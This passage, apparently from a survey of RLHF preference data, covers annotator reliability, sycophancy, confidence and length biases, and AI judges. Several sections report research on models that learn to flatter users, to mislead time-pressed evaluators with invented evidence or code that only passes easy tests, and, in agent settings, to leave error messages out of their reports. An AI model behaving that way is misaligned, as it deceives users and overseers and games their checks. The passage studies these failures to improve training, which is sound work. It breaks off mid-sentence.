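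For a single answer from a chatbot, the two formulas are the same. The regret of an answer is the best reward available for the prompt minus the reward of that answer. Subtracting one regret from the other cancels the best reward and leaves R₁ − R₂. The distinction matters when annotators judge part of a longer task. For example, a coding agent that spends its first ten minutes reading the right files may have made excellent decisions before producing any results.

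Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit whichever formula the developer planned to use. They first taught participants how many points everything in a simple driving game was worth, so that differences in what they valued could not explain the results. Showing participants each path's total reward or regret moved their choices towards the corresponding formula, as did training them to calculate one of the two. In a new game, participants trained to use total reward still did so, but training in regret had no clear effect, perhaps because the calculations had tired the participants.

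The simplest method was to change the question. Some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The first rewording moved choices significantly towards total reward. The second had only a small effect that could be chance, possibly because people already leaned towards regret. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and choices that fit the intended preference model better did not always lead to a better reward function. For example, the reward functions learned from people trained to use total reward were worse than those learned from untrained people. Still, a few words can change what annotators base their choices on, so developers of agents should tell them whether to judge the result or the decisions.

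### Checks to build into data collection

The most direct way to check whether an annotator's preferences are stable is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5 to 8% of each annotator's items be repeats, separated from the originals by at least 20 other items and preferably by a new session. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate that person's consistency. But for someone who makes the same choice 80% of the time, the standard error with 20 repeats is about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to spot someone who clicks at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators. The 100 repeats per person in the example would reduce the standard error to 4 points.

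Developers can test wording without buying extra labels by giving different annotators different versions of a question. The versions must mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the second adds a requirement. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is affecting the labels.

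Swapping the order of completions in repeated items tests whether position affects annotators' choices. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no bias towards the first or second response, so the problem may be small for human annotators, but the test takes almost no extra work when a project already repeats items. Keeping the original order in half of the repeats makes it possible to separate the effect of position from ordinary inconsistency. If people change 20% of their choices when the order stays the same and 30% when it is reversed, position probably accounts for the extra 10 points. The same study recorded how annotators read, and those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often. Reading patterns could therefore help identify close calls that need a second label.

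Showing annotators two identical answers is another useful test. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated the similarity of responses gave identical pairs the highest score in 46 of 48 judgements. In a preference task with a tie option, an annotator who rates one of two identical answers much better is either not reading them or inventing a preference.

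Annotators also need a way to decline. The eight-point scale that Bai and colleagues used had no midpoint, so everyone had to lean one way. A tie option helps, but "these are equally good" is evidence that the scores should be close, while "I can't judge" is no evidence about the scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered "can't tell" and left those responses out. An easy way to decline might tempt annotators to skip difficult pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues found that even low-confidence labels improved their reward model. A developer could therefore require a choice every time, add a separate box for "I have no real preference", and test whether training works better with or without the marked labels.

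None of these checks will detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". To address this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria, and replacing broad terms with narrower ones such as "accurate" or "clearly written".

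## Errors that annotators share

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

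Annotators may have preferred the copying models' summaries because copying was an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found the copying models accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles. A model trained on human-written summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. But accuracy does not obviously explain why annotators also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. That preference would make sense if, as suspected, they used copying as a quick check. Later evidence from Stiennon and colleagues fits this explanation. Their closely supervised annotators preferred a different model's summaries to the same kind of Reddit reference summary only about 65% of the time, after a correction for length.

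The original evaluation could not reveal the shortcut because its ratings came from the same workforce that had labelled the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", since training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how people label, and the same quirks then raise its ratings.

To reduce copying, Ziegler and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on human-written summaries. Copying fell to 6% on posts and 30% on articles, but only 11 of 30 post summaries and 20 of 30 article summaries were accurate. The researchers suggest changing the annotation task instead, by asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Annotators who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each problem is real.

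### More labels, more certainty

When annotators share a bias, collecting more labels only measures the bias more precisely. Suppose every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the more flattering of two equally good answers. The standard error of the measured bias is about 5 percentage points with 100 such comparisons and half a point with 10,000. The extra labels therefore give the reward model stronger evidence for scoring flattery higher. Taking majority votes amplifies the bias. A majority vote among three annotators favours the flattering answer 65% of the time, and a vote among 25 favours it about 85% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.4 with single labels and 1.7 with votes of 25.

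Optimisation then selects for whatever the reward model overrates. Let an answer's score be

s = q + ½f

where q is its quality and f is how flattering it is. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a developer samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will on average be 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.05 above it in flattery, though nobody wanted flattery. Choosing by quality alone would have given 2.34 and 0. The loss of quality is small, so someone comparing the model before and after would mostly notice that it had improved. With only four samples the flattery would have been 0.46, so it grows as selection gets stronger. Had the annotators' mistakes been independent of flattery, enough labels would have removed the ½f term.

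If flattery and quality have correlation ρ, the covariance of score and flattery becomes ρ + ½. Selection then makes answers more flattering when ρ is above −½ and less flattering when it is below. When a user is wrong about a fact, flattering answers tend to be bad ones, so a reward model that gives some weight to flattery can still make the policy more honest.

Lasting beliefs and tastes are one source of shared error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a change in annotators' state can also bias their preferences, and outlines an audit to detect the resulting pattern.

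### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

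To see whether annotators had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the annotator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also favoured truthful answers. No single feature had an effect of more than about six percentage points on an answer's chance of being preferred.

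The researchers also wrote a harder test, with 266 popular misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 samples using another reward model.

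The crowdworkers had no internet access or other fact-checking tools, so the experiment shows how well non-experts judge unaided, but not how much a search engine would have helped. Sharma and colleagues also suggest combining more people's judgements, but that would make errors more likely on misconceptions that most annotators find convincing.

A simple change made the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model somewhat, but consistently, less sycophantic. The team added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, to the start of every conversation before the reward model scored it. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model still chose a sycophantic answer from 4,096 samples about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a hypothetical perfect judge. Even the perfect judge sometimes failed because it could only choose among the answers it was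 given, and the model writing them had been told to be sycophantic.

### When training amplifies agreement

Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation had mixed effects. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary samples, the answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked, and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem.

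Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how both can happen. They prove that agreement becomes more common when it goes together with high scores among the answers the starting model already gives. For light optimisation, the change in the share of agreeing answers to a prompt is approximately

(1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

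where p is the share of agreeing answers at the start and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points above every correcting one. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty agrees 29% of the time if β is 1, and 65% if β is 0.25.

In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the sign of the score difference depends on the annotators' average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction, not simply on which answer they usually prefer. Suppose that in nine out of ten equally common pairs, 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, where agreeing is a glaring error, 99% prefer the correction. The one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones, giving an average log-odds of about −0.1, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

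The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

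Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. In the example above, it is 0.5 points, equal to the unwanted advantage. They have not tested this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, and a model trained with the penalty might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by accepting a question's false premise without comment.

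### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days users reported that it praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also acknowledged that it had not tested adequately for sycophancy and had set aside the misgivings of people who tried the model before release.

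A thumbs-up is different evidence from a paid annotator's comparison of two answers. The user usually sees only one answer, has no instructions about what to reward, and is the person being flattered. The episode therefore shows what can happen when developers train on users' approval, but it is weak evidence that paid annotators prefer flattery. According to OpenAI, the older reward signal had worked against flattery.

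Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the same distinction matters for comparisons. A person who both writes the prompt and labels the answers may prefer the answer that repeats their own mistake. Having someone else label the answers could reduce this bias, because that person might not share the mistake. The researchers have not tested this, and a different labeller would not help with misconceptions that are common among annotators.

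### How much comes from annotators

Two studies from late 2026 question whether annotators are mostly to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is often right. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's grades matched the majority human label 92% of the time on a sample of 299 items.

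| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest in the first two datasets and almost absent in the third. It is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims in the first two datasets, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. But for invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, fits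 Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the conjecture is right.

A weak preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's annotators chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley-Terry model. If that gap applied equally to false beliefs, a model that agreed with them 20% of the time before optimisation would do so about half the time under the optimal policy for β = 0.25. This calculation is rough because the true gap varies with the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may learn that agreement in general earns reward, even if every label is right. They recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims,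 and reweighting the data where needed.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Their three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers, echoed users' opinions or spared users' feelings by being less candid. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

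This is good evidence that sycophancy can arise before the preference stage, but weaker evidence about human annotators. For at least two of these models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, most of the preference labels came from AI judges or from fixed rules about which model's answer to prefer. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the supervised data came from leading models that had already gone through preference training. Human preferences could therefore have entered the new models through the demonstrations. In all three models, the chosen answers in the preference data activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did.

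Stages after preference training also matter. OLMo 3's largest rise on the test of users' opinions, 11.7 points, came during the later training with verifiable rewards. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. This effect occurs while the model is in use, so better preference labels alone may not prevent it.

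### Confidence and length

Annotators also reward answers for sounding right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to check models' answers for specific errors and another to rate the same answers' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had supplied lowered it much less.

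The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write more confidently or more cautiously. They annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in confident answers. They also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers therefore ranked the cautious and ordinary answers in the wrong order, and collecting more of their labels would not have corrected the mistake.

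Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the answers. This alone doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high quality ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The researchers' comparison with their own labels is stronger evidence, although they knew what they were looking for and were not entirely neutral.

Expert annotators are the natural remedy, but they are expensive and may share the bias, though to a lesser degree. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of knowledgeable annotators. Asking about each error separately is not enough. In one check, annotators marked an answer as less factual when it was shown with the wrong prompt, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgements.

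A preference for longer answers is harder to classify as an error, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. Some of the bias towards length also arises in the reward model, and better annotators would not fix that part. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued shortened summaries.

A developer can subtract points in proportion to length, or compare answers only with others of similar length. But a fixed penalty would also lower the score of a long answer to a question that needs one, and it could reward the policy for leaving out a necessary warning.

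Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models trained on Anthropic's data explicit inputs for answer length, toxicity, refusals and how closely the answer matched the prompt. The models' score for separating chosen from rejected answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The models fit the labels better, but part of that gain could come from fitting annotators' preference for longer answers. Removing the length input afterwards would not necessarily remove this bias, because the reward model can still detect an answer's length from its text.

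### Too little time

Annotators may not have time to check a long or technical answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training could exploit this. One model answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. Reinforcement learning made them more likely to approve the models' work but barely improved its correctness.

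| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Stories | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tried. One of its programs passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluators' first test.

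Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and nothing in its reward depended on whether its quotations were real. When the three gave a newer model and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full stories, and let the policy reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only this set-up and did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the cuts affected about a third of the prompts.

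Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot read every source. That reasonably describes some annotation work, but the people in their study could read the story, so the reward model had less information than they did. The time limits also applied only to the final evaluation, not to the people whose judgements trained the first reward model. The study shows only that a policy trained without access to the truth can become more persuasive to hurried people, not that ordinary preference labels have this effect.

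The evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Much more time would probably help with the stories, since the dataset's correct answers came from groups of people with no time limit. For harder tasks, Wen and colleagues suggest using AI systems that criticise an answer, write tests for it or debate its merits. They did not try these, and they note that most studies of such help have not used subtle, misleading errors.

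### Seeing only part of what happened

Giving annotators more time does not help if the evidence is missing. This is a growing problem with AI agents, which may run hundreds of commands and then show the annotator only a short report. Suppose a coding agent completes 70% of its tasks and reports every failure. An annotator who sees only the reports will approve 70% of them. If the agent learns to leave out error messages, every report looks successful and approval rises to 100%, although the agent still completes only 70% of its tasks.

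*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that feedback based on such partial observations can lead to deception, as in the missing error messages, or to overjustification, in which the agent puts effort into making its work look good even though the work itself suffers. For example, it might spend an hour on unnecessary checks because they look thorough in the report.

The proposed remedy is to model what the evaluator could see. If a report would look the same whether or not a task had failed, the reward model should not treat approval of the report as proof of success. In small proof-of-concept experiments, accounting for the missing information improved performance. The mathematical analysis assumes that the developer knows what evaluators believe about events they did not see. A further result allows for some error in that knowledge, but developers would still have to find out what evaluators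 assume. Showing evaluators the full record of commands would reduce the need to guess, but would give them much more to read in the same time.

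## AI judges in place of human annotators

A language model can read a long story or a full record of an agent's commands in seconds, and it costs far less than a person. Developers therefore use AI judges for many of the comparisons that annotators used to make, as UltraFeedback did with GPT-4. These labels no longer depend on hurried annotators, but they all reflect the tendencies of one model.

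### From a prompt to a label

The developer gives the judge a prompt with the criteria, the user's request and two completions marked A and B, and asks which is better. The judge's probabilities for its next token give a graded answer. If "A" gets 60% and "B" gets 20%, with the rest spread over other tokens, A's share of the two is 75%. Developers can train the reward model on this share instead of on a simple choice. Training then aims for a score gap of 1.1, at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins 75% of the time. A judge that reasons before answering usually puts almost all the probability on one answer, so developers may ask it to write down a probability instead.

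Judges can also favour a completion because of its position. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Answer X recommends vinegar and answer Y recommends lemon juice. When X comes first, the judge gives X 80%. When Y comes first, the judge gives Y 65%, which leaves X with 35%. The judge picks whichever answer comes first. Averaging X's two results gives 57.5%, a score gap of 0.3, whereas the first order alone would have given 1.4. In log-odds, coming first contributed about 1.0 of that 1.4 and X's content about 0.4.

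If a developer shows each pair only once, in random order, this position preference becomes random error, which weakens the labels but favours neither kind of answer. The labels become biased if one source's answers always take the same position. For example, if the newer model's answer always came first, the reward model would learn to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes that model's writing.

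### Principles and rubrics

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced Anthropic's human labels for harmlessness with an AI judge that applied written principles. A model trained only to be helpful answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The rewritten answers served as demonstrations for training a model that then wrote two answers to each prompt. The judge compared each pair under one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The reward model learned harmlessness from the judge's probabilities but still learned helpfulness from people's comparisons.

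When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the team got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. The judge's confidence was evidently a poor guide to how strongly the reward model should prefer one answer. Policies trained too long against the resulting reward model also became preachy and used stock reassurances.

Written principles move much of the human judgement from thousands of labels to a page of text, which outsiders can read and criticise. But the principles still have to be applied to particular cases, and what counts as "harmful" in each case now depends on the AI judge's training. Ghafouri and colleagues say their questions about whether labels measure real preferences also apply to constitutional AI.

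Rubrics leave less to interpretation. For an email about a refund, a rubric might give three points for stating the right amount, two for saying when the money will arrive and one for an apology. A reply with the amount and the apology but no date gets four points out of six. A developer who disagrees with the verdict can see which item caused it. However, the policy gets no reward for qualities missing from the rubric, and it may learn to do the minimum that satisfies each item.

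A rubric can also be the guide that human annotators use. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much such a guide helps on a difficult task. They had 19 models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and compared the choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. For five of the models, they varied whether the prompt included the researchers' scoring guide, examples of the researchers' judgements, or both.

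| Judge | Neither | Guide | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |

The guide helped all five models, but there were so few pairs that chance could explain the smaller gains. Examples helped some models and hurt others. In their written justifications, models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

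Model judges didn't always follow the guide even when they were given it. It told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications were based on that consideration. Removing the question from the prompt raised the five models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. A developer who wants a judge to ignore something should therefore remove it from the prompt where possible, rather than rely on an instruction.

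Asking about separate qualities can also reveal information that a judge leaves out of its overall verdict. Baig and colleagues asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was easier to carry out and which was more novel. The models' answers on importance had correlations of 0.56 to 0.83 with their own overall choices, but little correlation with the researchers' choices. Their answers on novelty had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices and almost none with their own. The novelty answers apparently captured something the researchers valued that did not affect the models' overall choices. A rubric with a separate item for novelty might have used this information, but a developer would need to check that on new pairs, because the pattern was found in the test set itself.

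### Position, length and self-preference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge on pairs of similar answers, and found that it gave the same verdict for only 65% of pairs after the two answers swapped places. Among the newer models tested in *TASTE*, swapping the order changed the stated probability by an average of 4 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model.

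Some of that movement is ordinary variation between repeated runs. Fable 5's probabilities moved by about 4 points when the researchers swapped the order, and by about as much when they repeated the question in the same order. The probabilities from one of the GPT-5.6 models moved 17 points after a swap and only 8 after a repeat, so position probably did affect that model.

Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to agree less with the researchers (correlation −0.46), even though the score averaged both orders. Averaging can cancel the effect of position, but the score still won't reflect the content if the judge's choices didn't depend on it.

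Answer length has also had large effects on AI judges' verdicts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had one GPT-4 model answer the same prompts normally, concisely and at length. An AI judge compared the concise and long answers with the normal ones. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the long answers 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, though some of the original gap may have reflected real differences in quality.

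Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is similarly hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may really be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, dealt with this by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, and much of this preference was justified. But when they were wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer. Having the judge reason at length before choosing reduced the problem.

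A judge's bias toward its own style gives neither completion much of an advantage when both come from the policy. This bias matters more when the answers come from many models, especially if the judge or a closely related model generated some of them. Length bias can affect the labels in either case, since two samples from one policy may differ greatly in length.

### One annotator for the whole dataset

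Replacing people with an AI judge makes some assumptions about annotators more plausible and others less so. The judge has no reason to rush and no financial incentive to skip the second completion. Its answers are often more repeatable than a person's, though this varies. When Baig and colleagues repeated a question unchanged, one model's stated probability moved by an average of 19 points.

An AI judge that favours neither answer can output a probability near 50%, while a person who has to click on one answer cannot record indifference. The developer loses this information if they convert every probability into a chosen and a rejected completion.

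AI judges also make fresh comparisons much easier to collect. Ziegler and colleagues needed people to keep labelling during reinforcement learning, and any delay in labelling held up training. An AI judge can compare the latest policy's completions whenever the developer wants, so the reward model doesn't have to rely on judgements of an older model's writing.

The main difficulty with using a single AI judge is that its mistakes can affect all the labels in the same way. Suppose that ten of 40 human annotators like bullet points, ten dislike them and the rest don't care. Their tastes roughly cancel out in the pooled labels. If one AI judge likes bullet points, all the labels favour them, and asking it again doesn't add anyone else's opinion. Contractors who secretly consult the same model create the same problem, but a developer who chose an AI judge at least knows about it.

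Using several judges from different companies can help if they make different mistakes, but they may make similar ones because developers often train one model on another's answers. A single judge satisfies the assumption that annotators can be treated as one person, but only because it has replaced the people who might have disagreed.

### The case for AI feedback

Early evidence for AI labels was strong. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on human labels and another on an AI judge's labels. They averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair of responses. People then compared the two policies' outputs.

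| Task | AI labels beat the supervised model | Human labels beat the supervised model | AI labels beat human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On a third task, harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the AI-trained policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels. Because people did the final evaluation, the AI judge's errors could inflate these results only if the evaluators shared them. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

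Later projects combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs. People verified a small part of the data, and language models used the verified examples as a guide to label more. In a second stage, reward models checked the remaining labels automatically. The team trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of the pairs, and these models led seven reward-model benchmarks at the time. The result shows that a limited amount of careful human work can support a much larger training set. But a reward model that checks an AI judge's labels cannot catch mistakes that both models make.

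### A task on which judges lag behind experts

Research proposals are harder to judge than summaries or everyday conversations, and no program can check which of two proposals is better. Baig and colleagues had a Claude model write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to assess them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

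The researchers initially agreed on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%. Averaging two partners' original scores did not help, so the discussions seem to have added information.

The team estimates that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time on the final 92 pairs. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the team sampled a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and compared the scores. A more standard measure, which only uses pairs where the same person scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

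Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%, but chance could explain that result. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to reach roughly 60%. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning came with a similar rise, from 46% to 58%, when it had to score proposals one at a time. Luck is a less likely explanation for a gain that appears in both formats, although both used the same pairs.

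Mistakes in the labels explain only part of the gap. By the arithmetic used for other annotators, if researchers agree 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 87% of the time. A judge that agreed with their labels 60% of the time would then be right about 64% of the time. Fable 5 also scored 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label.

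Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues report that both scored near chance, so general ability evidently does not guarantee agreement with these researchers.

Readers of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources. One commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The models also had no equivalent of the researchers' discussions, which had greatly improved the human labels.

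A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and Fable 5 did worst on pairs of this kind. With the question shown, it agreed with the researchers on 31% of same-question pairs and 69% of the others. It gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question. Ordinary preference labelling differs from this task because, in most chatbot data, a judge should focus on whether the response answers the question.

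### Deciding which pairs people should label

AI judges do well on some comparisons and badly on others, so a developer can use human annotators only for the pairs where they add most. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a way to choose those pairs. They started with MultiPref, a dataset whose pairs have both human and AI labels. They trained reward models on many different mixtures of the two kinds of label and measured how well each model performed. They then trained a second model to predict that performance from the kinds of pairs that had human labels. A developer can use these predictions to decide which pairs in a new dataset to send to people.

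The selected mixtures of human and AI labels beat both all-human and all-AI labels, by 7 to 13% on RewardBench. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Sending the hardest pairs to people may therefore waste money, perhaps because people struggle with those pairs too.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Another approach is to measure the judge's errors on a small set of pairs and correct for them throughout the dataset. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, do this while the reward model is training. The judge labels every pair, including a small set that people have also labelled. At each step, the method calculates three possible updates to the reward model:

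- H, from the human labels on the small set
- J, from the judge's labels on the same small set
- J′, from the judge's labels on the large set

It combines them as

update = J + a(H − J) + b(J′ − J)

The difference H − J measures how differently the judge's labels and people's labels push training. The difference J′ − J adds information from the large set. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 trains on AI labels alone, while setting a to 1 and b to 0 trains on human labels alone. With both at 1, the update follows the judge's labels on the large set, fully corrected for the errors seen on the small set.

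The same formula works for a single percentage. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. The judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 200 pairs that people have also labelled, the judge prefers it in 72% and people in 60%. With a and b both set to 1, the estimate is 72 − 12 − 2, or 58%.

This is right on average but noisy, because the 12-point correction comes from only 200 pairs. Earlier methods always kept a at 1. Frankel and colleagues prove that this usually leaves a minimum amount of noise, set by the number of human labels, which more AI labels cannot remove. They accept some of the judge's bias when doing so reduces the noise by more. When AI labels are plentiful, the best value is

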